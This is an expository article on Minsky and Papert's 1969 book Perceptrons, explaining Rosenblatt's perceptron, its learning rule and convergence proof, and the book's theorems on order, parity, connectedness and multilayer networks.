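# Minsky and Papert's Perceptrons: how proofs about one kind of network became a verdict on neural networks

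## What was a perceptron, and what was the quarrel about?

A perceptron is a device that adds up weighted yes-or-no features of an input and answers yes if the sum passes a threshold. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced it in 1957 at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. It soon became the best-known neural network, a system of many simple connected units that learns from examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such devices cannot compute. Many readers concluded that neural networks as a whole were a dead end, though such networks later became the basis of modern AI. How far the proofs supported that conclusion depends on which machines they covered.

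### Rosenblatt's machine

In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, the book that collected his work, Rosenblatt (1962) described the perceptron as "first and foremost a brain model". He used the word for a family of theoretical networks, and it irritated him that people thought it named a single piece of hardware.

The simplest useful perceptron has three kinds of unit. Sensory units form a "retina", and each switches on when light falls on its point. Each association unit adds up signals from some of the sensory units, over connections of fixed strength, and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. A response unit adds up the signals from the active association units, each multiplied by a weight, and gives the answer. Training changes only these weights.

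An association unit works as a small fixed test on the picture. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran's thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the most detailed history of the episode used here, describes units with two incoming connections of strength +1, one of strength −1, and a threshold of 2. Such a unit switches on only when both points with positive connections are lit and the point with the negative connection is dark. The response unit receives no information about the picture except which association units are on.

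Rosenblatt's group built a physical version, the Mark I, which filled a room. It had 400 photocells as its retina, 512 association units and 8 response units. An association unit could take up to 40 connections from the retina, and the builders chose these at random. They did so partly because some brain researchers of the time saw the brain's fine wiring as statistical, and partly to show that the machine, unlike a digital computer, needed no exact wiring plan. Small electric motors turned the variable resistors that stored the weights.

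### The learning rule and its guarantee

To train a perceptron, someone shows it a picture and compares its answer with the right one. If they match, nothing changes. If it answered no when the right answer was yes, the weight of every active feature goes up by a fixed step. If it answered yes when the right answer was no, those weights go down by the same step. In symbols, the change in weight *i* is η(*t* − *o*)*x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, *t* is the right answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), *o* is the perceptron's answer, and η is the size of the step.

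Suppose a perceptron has three features with weights 0.2, 0.5 and −0.4, a threshold of 0 and a step of 0.3. A picture activates the first and third features. The sum is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which is below the threshold, so the machine outputs no. If the right answer is yes, the step is added to the weights of the active features, which raises the first to 0.5 and the third to −0.1. The second stays the same because its feature was off. The same picture now gives 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is above the threshold, so the output is yes.

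That correction may have spoiled the answer to another picture with the same features, so it is not obvious that the process ever ends. By Rosenblatt's convergence theorem, if some setting of the weights sorts all the pictures correctly, the procedure will reach such a setting after a finite number of corrections. This holds for any starting weights and any order of the pictures, as long as each picture keeps coming back.

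Here is a short version of the argument for weights that start at zero and a step of 1. Let *w*\* be a correct setting, scaled to length one, and let γ be the smallest margin by which it gets any picture right. Every correction moves the current weights at least γ further in the direction of *w*\*, so after *k* corrections they have moved at least *k*γ in that direction. A correction happens only when the current sum is on the wrong side, so each one raises the squared length of the weights by at most *R*², where *R* is the length of the longest list of features. After *k* corrections, their length is at most *R*√*k*. Since *k*γ cannot exceed *R*√*k*, the number of corrections cannot exceed *R*²/γ².

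It is essential that the weights change only when the machine makes an error. Rosenblatt also examined a rule that adjusts them every time a picture is shown, whether or not the machine classifies it correctly, and found that this rule can undo a solution the machine already has. If two pictures share a feature and one is shown ten times as often, the weight on that feature shifts in favour of the frequent picture until the machine misclassifies the rare one.

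His first published proof of the theorem had gaps, which several colleagues helped him close. According to a footnote in the book, a shorter attempt by Papert, then new to the subject, contained "several logical errors".

The guarantee holds only if a solution exists. Rosenblatt showed that one always exists if the machine has a separate association unit for every possible picture. With 400 points that are either on or off, this takes 2⁴⁰⁰ units, or about 10¹²⁰, and he conceded that the construction was "of little practical interest". He also proved that when the pictures outnumber the association units, there is some way of dividing them into yes and no that no weights can produce. The Mark I had 512 association units, so this applies to any set of 513 pictures.

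None of this was in dispute. In an interview quoted by Olazaran, Minsky said that he had not believed the convergence claim at first and had "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it. In an earlier paper, *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert also took it as known that a perceptron can learn any discrimination within its potential ability. They wanted to know how much that ability covered.

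### Exclusive-or

The smallest function that a single threshold unit cannot compute is exclusive-or, or XOR, which is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. A unit connected directly to the two inputs has weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold θ. With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the answer must be no, so θ must be greater than 0. With only one input on, the answer must be yes, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be at least θ. Their sum is then at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit answers yes when both inputs are on, although the correct answer is no.

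A drawing with the four possible inputs as the corners of a square shows the same thing. A threshold unit amounts to a straight line with the yes answers on one side and the no answers on the other. The two yes corners of XOR lie on one diagonal and the two no corners on the other, so no straight line can separate them. Mathematicians call a function linearly separable if such a line exists, or a flat surface when there are more than two inputs. XOR is the two-point case of parity, the function whose answer is yes when the number of active points is odd.

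This is a proof of a representation limit, meaning that no setting of the weights computes the function. More training would not help, and the learning rule would go on correcting the weights forever. A training limit, by contrast, is a failure to find good weights even though they exist.

Adding one unit between input and output, called a hidden unit, is enough to let the network compute XOR. The hidden unit can receive both inputs with weight 1 and have a threshold of 1.5, so that it switches on only when both inputs are on. The output unit then receives both inputs directly with weight 1 and the hidden unit with weight −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

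| First input | Second input | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | no |

A person chose these weights by hand. How to make a network learn them in problems of any size was still unsolved in the 1960s.

Rosenblatt knew about the limit. He notes in his book that a system with its sensory units wired directly to the response unit cannot represent every classification, and he leaves the reader to check this. The limit was no objection to the Mark I, because an association unit connected to both points can do the job of the hidden unit.

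### What "single-layer" means

Writers on perceptrons count layers differently, which has caused a good deal of confusion. Rosenblatt counted layers of units, so he called the basic machine a "three-layer" perceptron and kept "multi-layer" for machines with further layers of association units, even if all their connections were fixed. Someone who counts layers of connections will find two in the basic machine. Olazaran counts only the connections that training can change, which leaves one layer, so he calls the machine single-layer. A reader who takes "single-layer" to mean that the inputs run straight to the output will wrongly conclude that the Mark I could not have computed XOR.

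Olazaran's way of counting layers, by their learned weights, is the useful one. In a single-layer perceptron, only the last set of weights is learned, and the features that feed it are fixed. A multilayer network has at least one further layer of learned weights between input and output. The XOR network above is a single-layer perceptron if its hidden unit is fixed in advance, because that unit is then just another fixed feature. It is a multilayer network if training has to find the hidden unit's weights.

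### The publicity of 1958 and the rival approach

In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research, which paid for the project, presented it to the press in Washington. The Mark I did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulation on an IBM 704 computer. Olazaran, citing newspaper reports, writes that the program was tested on 100 squares, each on the left or right of a field, and identified the correct side 97 times. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

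The forecast went far beyond what the test had shown. A simple perceptron classifies patterns by how much they overlap on its retina, and squares on the left light up different parts of the retina from squares on the right. The perceptron had therefore learned to tell left from right without learning anything about squares.

Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. His complaint is only half fair, because that same summer Rosenblatt (1958) announced in his laboratory's own bulletin that there would soon be a machine able to perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". Yet the learning rule with the convergence guarantee needs a trainer who knows the right answer for every picture.

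Such claims angered researchers in symbolic AI, who were trying to build intelligence from explicit symbols and programmed rules. Rosenblatt's approach, which people later called connectionism, used networks of simple units with learned connections. The leading symbolic researchers were Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at Carnegie, John McCarthy, who went on to Stanford, and Minsky at MIT. Their programs proved theorems and played chess. Symbolic researchers began by describing precisely what a machine should do and then wrote a program to do it, whereas Rosenblatt preferred to start with a loosely specified network and find out what it could do.

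So the two camps disagreed about where to begin, especially about learning. Olazaran quotes Minsky's view, from 1968, that researchers should put off the question of how machines acquire knowledge until they better understood how to represent it. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the main collection of early AI papers in 1963, left neural networks out because they considered the field's progress "barely discernible".

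### The limits Rosenblatt listed himself

By 1962 Rosenblatt was much more careful than he had been in 1958. He listed five deficiencies of the basic perceptron: it might have to be excessively large, it might take too long to learn, it depended too much on an outside judge, it generalised poorly, and it could not pick out the essential parts of a complicated scene. A perceptron that had learned to tell circles from triangles in the lower half of its retina would have to learn again for the upper half. To add a million digits, it would need an internal representation of every possible string of a million digits, whereas a system that could attend to one digit at a time and keep a running total would need only about 10⁸ states.

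He thought that machines with more layers, or with connections among the association units, could largely remove the first four defects. This was more a research plan than a result, since much of the mathematics for those machines gave no usable numbers. He was openly unsure about the fifth defect, which included difficulty in separating a figure from its background and in recognising relations such as one shape lying inside another. Olazaran quotes him calling these problems "the most baffling impediments" to further progress.

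Olazaran equates the figure-and-background problem with connectedness, the question of whether the active points of a picture form one piece, which became a central topic of Minsky and Papert's book. The two problems are similar but not identical, since picking a figure out of clutter takes more than checking that it is connected. Rosenblatt's book mentions connectedness by name only as one of the cues by which people see a shape as a single thing. He reported a difficulty without proving anything about it, and hoped that other kinds of perceptron might overcome it.

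Minsky had identified the same weakness in the simple perceptron a year earlier. In a 1961 survey, which Olazaran quotes, he wrote that randomly connected nets of this kind could "probably never" recognise "the class of figures having two separated parts". Rosenblatt took the weakness as a reason to study richer networks, but Minsky took it as a reason to doubt that one could get far by starting from unstructured networks at all.

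In 1951, as a graduate student in mathematics at Princeton, Minsky had set out with the physics student Dean Edmonds to build one of the first neural network machines, also with Navy money. He had since given up that line of work. He and Rosenblatt had known each other since they were at the Bronx High School of Science, and their arguments at conferences drew an audience. Papert was a South African mathematician who had spent several years in Geneva working on learning with the psychologist Jean Piaget. He came to MIT in 1963, and at about that time he and Minsky decided to find out what they could prove in place of "probably never".

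## What did the theorems prove?

To replace "probably never" with a theorem, Minsky and Papert needed a way to measure how hard a property is for a perceptron. They used the property's order, which is the smallest number *k* for which some perceptron computes the property using only features that each depend on at most *k* points.

The definition of order restricts only how many points each feature may depend on. A feature may be any yes-or-no function of its points, and the points may lie anywhere in the picture. The perceptron may have any number of features, with weights of any size. So if every feature depends on fewer points than a predicate's order, the perceptron cannot represent that predicate, however many features it has.

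### Why they restricted the features

If a feature may depend on the whole picture, it can compute the answer by itself. A perceptron could compute connectedness with a single feature that is on when the picture is connected and has a weight of 1. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) wrote, "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory." Rosenblatt's proof that a perceptron can represent every classification relied on having no such restrictions, because each unit it used depended on every point in the picture.

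Minsky and Papert also had a practical reason to care how much of the picture each test had to take in. The perceptron was appealing because it judged the whole picture by combining many small tests that could all run at the same time. If one test has to take in the whole picture, that test has to do the difficult part of the work.

Minsky and Papert first limited the distance between the points that a feature could depend on. In a diameter-limited perceptron, each feature depends only on a patch of fixed size. They came to find it more interesting to limit the number of points, and most of the book is about this limit, called the order.

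Some properties have surprisingly low order, such as having exactly *M* active points. A perceptron whose features are single points, all with the same weight, can only test whether the number of active points is above or below some value. It can test for exactly *M* if it also has a feature for every pair of points, which is on when both are active. When *k* points are active, *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs are on. If each point has weight 2*M* − 1 and each pair has weight −2, the sum is *M*² − (*k* − *M*)². This equals *M*² when *k* = *M* and is smaller otherwise, so a threshold just below *M*² accepts only pictures with exactly *M* active points. The property has order 2 however large the picture is. With two points and *M* = 1, the property is XOR.

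### Parity needs a feature that covers every point

Parity, the property of having an odd number of active points, has the highest order possible. For a picture with *n* points, parity has order *n*, so a perceptron that computes it needs at least one feature that depends on every point.

The first step replaces all the features with simpler ones called masks, each of which is on exactly when every point in a chosen set is active. If *a* and *b* are 1 for active points and 0 for inactive ones, the mask on both points is the product *ab*. The feature "*a* is on and *b* is off" is *a*(1 − *b*), or *a* − *ab*, which is a weighted sum of two masks. Any feature that depends on *j* points is likewise a weighted sum of masks on at most *j* points. So masks of at most *k* points are enough for any perceptron of order *k*.

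In this form, the perceptron's sum is a polynomial in the points, and the order of a property is the lowest degree of a polynomial whose sign gives the right answers. Complexity theorists now call this number the threshold degree (Sherstov 2009, *Optimal bounds for sign-representing the intersection of two halfspaces by polynomials*).

The second step gives all masks of the same size the same weight. Suppose a perceptron with a threshold of zero computes parity. (An extra feature that is always on can replace any other threshold.) Shuffling the points of a picture does not change how many are active. If that number is odd, the perceptron's weighted sum is positive for every shuffled version of the picture, so the total over all shuffles is positive. If it is even, every sum is zero or negative, and so is the total. These totals therefore define another perceptron that computes parity. Its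 weights are the same for all masks of a given size, because the shuffles turn a mask into every mask of that size equally often.

This is a case of the group invariance theorem, which many of the book's proofs use. Suppose a property stays the same under a group of rearrangements of the points, and the rearrangements turn the perceptron's features only into features it already has. If the perceptron can compute the property, it can do so with equal weights on any features that the rearrangements turn into one another.

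The third step is to count the masks that are on. If *k* points are active, the number of *j*-point masks that are on is C(*k*, *j*), the number of ways of choosing *j* points from *k*. For a fixed *j*, this is a polynomial of degree *j* in *k*. For example, C(*k*, 2) is *k*(*k* − 1)/2. The perceptron's sum is therefore a polynomial in *k* alone, and its degree is at most the size of the largest mask.

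Finally, this polynomial must be zero or negative at *k* = 0, positive at 1, zero or negative at 2, and so on up to *n*. Switching *n* times requires a degree of at least *n*, so the largest mask must cover all *n* points.

For three points, one polynomial that computes parity is *k* − 2C(*k*, 2) + 4C(*k*, 3), where *k* is the number of points that are on. Each single point has weight 1, each pair −2, and the triple 4.

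| Active points | Single points on | Pairs on | Triples on | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 − 6 + 4 = 1 |

Without the triple, the sum would be a polynomial of degree at most 2, so its graph would be a parabola or a straight line. The graph would have to cross zero three times, rising above it, falling below it and rising above it again, but neither shape can cross zero more than twice.

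*Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* proves that a perceptron built only from masks needs every mask on one or more points to compute parity, 2ⁿ − 1 in all. Suppose the mask on some set of points were missing, and all the points outside that set were switched off. The perceptron would then compute the parity of the set using only masks smaller than the set. This contradicts the theorem that parity requires a mask covering every point.

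Most yes-or-no functions have high order. Anthony (2026), in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree*, settled a 1991 conjecture by proving that when *n* is even, almost every function of *n* points has order *n*/2, and that when *n* is odd, the order is almost always one of the two whole numbers next to *n*/2. A function chosen at random is therefore almost always far beyond perceptrons with small features, and parity needs features about twice as large as such a function does. The parity theorem is striking because parity is easy to describe, whereas nobody would expect a simple machine to compute a random function.

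### The weights double with each extra point

The weights 1, −2 and 4 in the three-point example are the smallest in magnitude that work, if the sum for an odd number of points must exceed the sum for an even number by at least 1. Call the weights for single points, pairs and triples *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃. Going from no active points to one adds *b*₁ to the sum, so *b*₁ must be at least 1. Going from one to two adds *b*₁ + *b*₂, and the sum must fall by at least 1, so *b*₂ can be at most −1 − *b*₁, which is −2 or lower. Going from two to three adds *b*₁ + 2*b*₂ + *b*₃, and the sum must rise by at least 1, so *b*₃ must be at least 4.

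Minsky and Papert proved in chapter 10 that this pattern continues. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023), a commentary on the book's proofs, gives 2ʲ⁻¹ as the general lower bound on the size of the weight shared by the *j*-point masks. This shared weight is an average, so if a perceptron's weights are unequal, some of them must be at least as large.

For 20 points, the largest weight is therefore at least 524,288, more than half a million times the smallest weight in the pattern. Minsky and Papert reckoned that once a picture had more than about 20 points, no simple analogue device could store the range of weights that some properties require.

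The effect on learning is just as bad. If the weights start at zero and the step is 1, the weights remain whole numbers, so the odd and even sums in a finished perceptron differ by at least 1. The mask on all *n* points must then reach a weight of size at least 2ⁿ⁻¹. That mask is on only when the entire picture is active, and each correction changes its weight by 1, so the trainer would have to correct the machine on that picture at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ times, or over half a million times for 20 points. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* describes the effect on learning machines as "practically fatal". Rosenblatt's convergence theorem still holds, since the number of corrections is finite, but the number is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

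The perceptron also needs a lot of memory. With *n* bits for each of its 2ⁿ weights, it needs twice as much as a plain list of all the pictures with an even number of active points. In a passage that Liu quotes, Minsky and Papert write that needing so much memory "strains the idea that the machine is making some kind of abstraction".

The theorem about order holds for features of any kind, but the doubling depends on the features being masks. If a perceptron has a feature that computes parity, that feature needs a weight of only 1.

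### Connectedness with short-range features

To define connectedness, Minsky and Papert divided the picture into small squares and counted two squares as adjacent if they share an edge. A figure is connected if a path of adjacent active squares links every two of its active squares.

The proof against diameter-limited perceptrons takes only four figures. In one set that works, each figure has three long horizontal bars, one above another, with a short vertical link at each end. Each link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one.

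| Left link joins | Right link joins | Pieces | Connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| top and middle | top and middle | 2 | no |
| middle and bottom | top and middle | 1 | yes |
| top and middle | middle and bottom | 1 | yes |
| middle and bottom | middle and bottom | 2 | no |

The proof uses bars so long that no feature can reach both ends. The first figure is disconnected, so its sum must be at or below the threshold. Moving either the left link or the right link alone connects the figure, so each move must raise the sum past the threshold. Moving both links produces the fourth figure, and because no feature depends on both ends, the sum rises by the two increases added together. Either increase was enough by itself, so the perceptron classifies the fourth figure as connected, although it is in two pieces. The two ends act like the inputs of XOR, since the figure is connected only when exactly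 one link has moved.

Minsky and Papert point out that this argument involves neither learning nor probability. It applies to any number of features and any weights, as long as each feature depends only on its own patch.

Diameter-limited perceptrons fail in the same way on much simpler properties. They cannot tell whether a picture has exactly one active point. Adding a first point has to raise the sum past the threshold, and adding a second point far away raises it further, so the perceptron wrongly accepts two points as well. Yet this property has order 2, because a feature that depends on two distant points can detect the second one.

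On the other hand, such a perceptron can recognise triangles, and *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* describes how. One set of features counts corners. Another set detects anything that does not belong in a triangle, such as the loose end of a line, and has a weight so large that a single detection rules the picture out. The perceptron accepts any picture with fewer than four corners and nothing forbidden, including a blank one. A similar method works for rectangles but cannot single out squares.

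### Connectedness with features that reach anywhere

The argument about the bars no longer works when a feature can combine points from both ends. A stricter kind of machine, which outputs yes only if all its features do, illustrates what a proof for such features has to deal with. Suppose the machine is meant to recognize connected figures, and each feature depends on at most *k* points. If a figure consists of two filled rows with an empty row of *k* + 1 squares between them, it is disconnected, so at least one feature must output no. The middle row has more than *k* squares, so that feature does not depend on all of them. Filling in a square it does not depend on connects the figure, but the feature still outputs no, and the machine wrongly rejects the figure.

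In a perceptron, other features can outweigh one that counts against connectedness, so Minsky and Papert had to extend the argument by using more rows. Suppose a grid has seven rows of four squares, and the first, third, fifth and seventh rows are filled. The figure is connected exactly when each of the three rows in between has at least one filled square bridging the gap.

A perceptron of order 2 already fails on this small picture. Six bridging squares can be placed with 4, 1 and 1 in the three rows, which makes the figure connected, or with 3, 3 and 0, which leaves it disconnected. Both figures have six bridging squares, six pairs of bridging squares in the same row, and nine pairs in different rows. By the group invariance theorem, if a perceptron of order 2 could solve the problem, there would be one whose answer depended only on those three numbers, and it would have to give both figures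 the same answer.

For larger orders, Minsky and Papert used the one-in-a-box theorem. Given *m* boxes of 4*m*² points each, a perceptron must have order at least *m* to detect whether every box contains at least one active point. The proof averages the perceptron's sum over rearrangements of the points within each box. This gives a polynomial in *x*₁ to *x*ₘ, the numbers of active points in the boxes, with a degree no higher than the perceptron's order. The polynomial must be positive when every box has an active point, and zero or negative otherwise.

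Let *x*₁ = (*t* − 1)², *x*₂ = (*t* − 3)², and so on up to *x*ₘ = (*t* − (2*m* − 1))², where *t* is a whole number from 0 to 2*m*. Exactly one box is empty when *t* is odd, and none is empty when *t* is even. The polynomial therefore changes sign 2*m* times as *t* increases, so its degree in *t* is at least 2*m*. Since each *x*ᵢ is quadratic in *t*, that degree is also at most twice the order of the perceptron, so the order is at least *m*.

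The rest of the proof is a reduction, an argument that turns one problem into another. The picture has 2*m* + 1 rows of 4*m*² squares each, with every other row filled, starting with the first. The *m* rows in between are the boxes. The figure is connected exactly when every box contains a filled square, so a perceptron that computes connectedness would also solve the one-in-a-box problem. Fixing some of the squares never raises the order, so connectedness has order at least *m* on this picture. The picture has about 8*m*³ squares, so the required order grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of squares.

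### How large the features must be

The cube-root bound seems too weak to support the claim in the book's introduction that, on a retina of 100 by 100 squares, a perceptron that detects connectedness needs features that each depend on "many hundreds of points". The largest version of the row figure that fits on such a retina has eleven rows of 100 squares. This is the case *m* = 5, so the proof shows only that some feature must depend on at least five points.

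The remark is about a toroidal retina, on which the left edge joins the right edge and the top joins the bottom, as on a doughnut. For that surface Minsky and Papert used a different reduction, drawing a figure with a row of switches that take up twelve squares each. Each switch has two settings, and the figure forms either one piece or two depending on whether the number of switches in one of the settings is odd. A perceptron for connectedness can therefore be made to compute the parity of the switches, so the parity theorem applies. The order is at least one twelfth of the number of points, which is 833 for a retina of 10,000 points.

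The figure needs paths that can pass one another without touching, which is possible on a torus or in three dimensions but not on a flat sheet. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* states in a late note that, on a flat sheet, the order grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of points. For 10,000 points, that suggests an order nearer 100 than five. Wang (2000) gives the same bound in *On Connectedness*.

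The one-in-a-box property does not need much more than the cube root, so improving on that bound took a different reduction. According to *Hardness Amplification and the Approximate Degree of Constant-Depth Circuits* (2013), the computer scientists Klivans and Servedio proved that the cube-root bound is tight, to within a logarithmic factor, for the whole class of moderately sized logical formulas that includes the property.

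All these bounds concern how a perceptron's requirements grow with the size of the retina. Wang notes that on a retina of any fixed size, a perceptron can compute connectedness with one feature for each connected figure. However, the number of connected figures grows exponentially with the size of the retina. Wang describes the theorem as a negative result about scaling.

The Mark I had at most 40 connections per unit. Parity over its 400 points has order 400, so the machine could not compute it. For connectedness, even the toroidal bound is only about 33, so the bounds on order do not settle whether units with 40 connections could compute it on so small a retina. The more obvious obstacle is that the machine had only 512 units, connected at random. Minsky and Papert thought it hopeless to expect a modest random collection to include the features that such a property needs.

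### Two easy properties can make a hard one

The And/Or theorem limits a perceptron's ability to make complicated judgements by combining simple ones. If a picture is divided into three equal regions, A, B and C, a perceptron with single-point features can tell whether A has more active points than C by giving each point in A the weight 1 and each point in C the weight −1. It can tell whether B has more than C in the same way. Each of these properties has order 1, but the order needed to tell whether both are true grows without limit as the regions get larger.

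The proof again turns the perceptron into a polynomial, this time in the three numbers of active points. If a fixed order were enough for regions of every size, there would be a polynomial *f*(*u*, *v*), where *u* is the lead of A over C and *v* the lead of B over C, that is never negative when both leads are positive and never positive otherwise. Both leads are positive in a quarter of the plane with its corner at the origin. The upper half of the vertical axis is one edge of this quarter, so *f* has to change sign across it. A polynomial that changes sign across half of a straight line also changes sign across the other half, except perhaps at isolated points. But below the origin, both sides of the axis lie outside the quarter, so *f* cannot be positive on either. Only a polynomial that is zero everywhere satisfies these conditions, and Minsky and Papert show that *f* cannot be zero everywhere.

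Minsky and Papert claimed that there is a pair of properties for which both the "and" and the "or" have high order, but their printed proof had a gap. Bruce and Easdown (1992), in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*, noticed that the argument gives one pair for "and" and possibly a different pair for "or". They repaired the proof using the property of having a majority of points active in each of two separate regions, and extended the result to combinations of more than two properties.

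How quickly the order grows depends on the pair. *The Intersection of Two Halfspaces Has High Threshold Degree* (2009) shows that for two majorities the growth is only logarithmic, so squaring the number of points doubles the order, which is a mild limit in practice. Later the same year, Sherstov constructed pairs of order-1 properties whose conjunction has an order proportional to the number of points, the worst possible up to a constant factor. This established how high the order can get, forty years after the book proved that combining easy properties can raise it.

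### What small features can do

Convexity has order at most 3, though it looks about as hard as connectedness. A figure is not convex if a point between two of its points lies outside it. A perceptron can therefore use one feature for each pair of points, which is on when both points are in the figure and their midpoint is not, and answer yes if no feature is on. Being the outline of a complete circle has order at most 4, because any three points determine a circle and a fourth can be checked against it.

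The book also has a positive result about topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending. The Euler number of a figure is the number of its pieces minus the number of its holes. Liu explains that it equals the number of active squares, minus the number of adjacent active pairs, plus the number of fully active two-by-two blocks. A ring of eight active squares around an empty one has eight adjacent pairs and no blocks, so its Euler number is 0, which matches its one piece and one hole. Since no feature in this sum depends on more than four squares, the Euler number has order 4.

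Minsky and Papert proved that if a property depends only on a figure's topology, and its order stays below some fixed limit as the picture grows, then it depends only on the Euler number, which is the number of pieces minus the number of holes. A perceptron with small features can compute this difference, but in general it can't compute either number separately. All four of the figures made from three bars have Euler number 1, because the connected ones have one piece and no holes, while the disconnected ones have two pieces and one hole.

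The difficulty of recognizing connectedness therefore depends on which pictures are allowed. If every picture has at least one active square and no holes, the Euler number is the number of pieces, so even a diameter-limited perceptron with two-by-two features can test for connectedness by checking that this number is less than 2.

A perceptron can be impractical even when the order is low. On a retina of 10,000 points, the method for recognising convexity can require tens of millions of features. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* also warns that noise may upset the sum because the thresholds are sharp, and that a slight change in a pattern's definition can make it unrecognisable.

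Some low-order constructions also need enormous weights. Liu describes one that tests whether a pattern on a line is symmetric, wherever it lies. Each pair of active points brackets part of the line, and small features check whether that part is symmetric. The widest bracket must outweigh all the narrower ones combined, so the weights grow roughly as the square of *d*!, where *d* is the bracket's width and *d*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *d*. For a width of ten, this is about 10¹³.

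The order of a property can also rise when a figure is no longer alone in the picture. Liu reports that being a single horizontal line across the picture has order 2, but containing such a line among other things has no fixed order. The same is true of a hollow square. This is close to Rosenblatt's figure-and-background problem, and Minsky and Papert supplied proofs for particular cases.

### A short program for connectedness

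In chapter 9 Minsky and Papert asked how hard these properties are to compute for a machine that works one step at a time. Parity is trivial for such a machine. A program can go through the points in turn and switch between "even" and "odd" at each active one, so it needs to remember only its place in the picture and one bit.

Testing for connectedness takes more ingenuity. The program in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* works on figures that have smooth enough boundaries and do not touch the edge of the picture. It scans the squares in a fixed order until it finds the first active one, then continues scanning. Each time it passes from an inactive square to an active one, it follows the boundary it has reached. If it comes to a square that is earlier in the scanning order than the one where it began following the boundary, the boundary belongs to a piece it has already found, and it resumes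 scanning. If it returns to its starting square without reaching an earlier one, it has found a new piece, so it stops and reports that the figure is disconnected. If it reaches the end of the picture, the figure is connected.

At any moment the program has to store only its position in the scan and its position on the boundary, which takes 28 bits for a picture of 100 by 100 squares. It never examines a boundary square more than three times.

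Connectedness, which demands ever larger features in a perceptron, is thus easy for a small program to compute. Minsky and Papert thought this was because connectedness is serial by nature. What the program examines next depends on what it has found so far, whereas a perceptron computes all its features independently and combines them in one sum. The comparison is not quite even, because the program needs thousands of steps in sequence, while a perceptron can compute all its features at once. It also leaves out learning, since a person wrote the program. Minsky and Papert wanted to know more generally how much parallel hardware it takes to save a given amount of time, and they regarded connectedness as a test case.

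Each result depends on a particular condition, and several of the limits disappear or shrink when that condition goes.

| Result | Condition | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of *n* points has order *n* | Every feature depends on fewer than *n* points | One feature that covers the picture computes parity alone |
| Parity needs weights of size 2ⁿ⁻¹ | All the features are masks, and odd and even sums differ by at least 1 | Features that test whether more than *j* points are active, for each *j*, need only the weights 1 and −1 |
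| No diameter-limited perceptron computes connectedness | Features are small compared with the picture, and figures may have holes | If there are no holes, two-by-two features are enough |
| The order of connectedness grows without limit | The picture keeps growing | At any fixed size, one feature for each connected figure is enough, though their number is exponential |
| Two order-1 properties can have a conjunction of unbounded order | A single weighted sum of small features must decide both | Two perceptrons can each decide one property, and a further unit can combine their answers |
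| Only functions of the Euler number have bounded order | The property depends only on topology | Geometric properties such as convexity can also have low order |
| A program decides connectedness while storing two positions | Each step can depend on earlier results | If all the tests are independent and feed one sum, they must cover more and more points as the picture grows |

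## What did the book say about networks with more layers?

The theorems apply to devices whose output depends on one weighted sum of limited features. Minsky and Papert proved very little about networks with more layers of learned weights. They gave their opinion of such networks in the last chapter, chapter 13, which Liu describes as mostly interpretation and brief lessons for the reader.

### The "sterile" passage

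In section 13.2, Minsky and Papert answered an imagined student who asks whether they have considered perceptrons with many layers. They replied that, apart from Gamba perceptrons, which have two layers of threshold units, they had not found any "really interesting class of multilayered machine" whose principles seemed closely related to the perceptron's. They then discussed the possible machines according to the restrictions placed on them.

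In a machine with loops, signals can return to units they have already passed through, so the machine can store a result and use it later. With enough units, it can do whatever a computer can. Asking what such machines compute therefore raises all the questions of automata theory, the general study of abstract machines.

A machine without loops, but with an order restriction at each layer, can compute only properties of finite order. For example, the restriction might limit each unit below the output to 10 inputs. A first-layer unit then depends on at most 10 points of the picture, a second-layer unit on at most 100 and a third-layer unit on at most 1,000. An output unit that adds up any number of third-layer units is therefore a perceptron of order at most 1,000, however large the picture.

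This result covers only a narrow class of multilayer networks. The number of layers has to stay fixed as the picture grows, because otherwise a tree of small XOR networks can compute parity. Each level of the tree halves the number of signals, so nine levels are enough for the 400 points of the Mark I. The result also has to restrict connections, not just the order of each unit, because the And/Or theorem shows that two perceptrons of order 1 and a unit that combines their answers can compute a property of unbounded order.

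Minsky and Papert wrote that if the only restriction on a network is the absence of loops, "the monster of vacuous generality once more raises its head". Their introduction had warned against "the vacuous generality of a theory with more definitions than theorems". A loop-free network with no limit on its size or connections can compute every yes-or-no function of the picture, so no such function can be proved beyond its reach. They were objecting that unrestricted networks were too powerful to have an interesting theory of limits, not that they were too weak. Limiting the number of units or layers would have given them something to prove, and complexity theorists later worked with such limits.

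Minsky and Papert thought the perceptron had been worth studying because of its linearity, its learning theorem and its simplicity as a model of parallel computation. They saw "no reason to suppose that any of these virtues carry over" to machines with many layers. But they considered it "an important research problem to elucidate (or reject)" their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They added that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for multilayer machines, or a profound reason why nobody had produced an interesting theorem of this kind.

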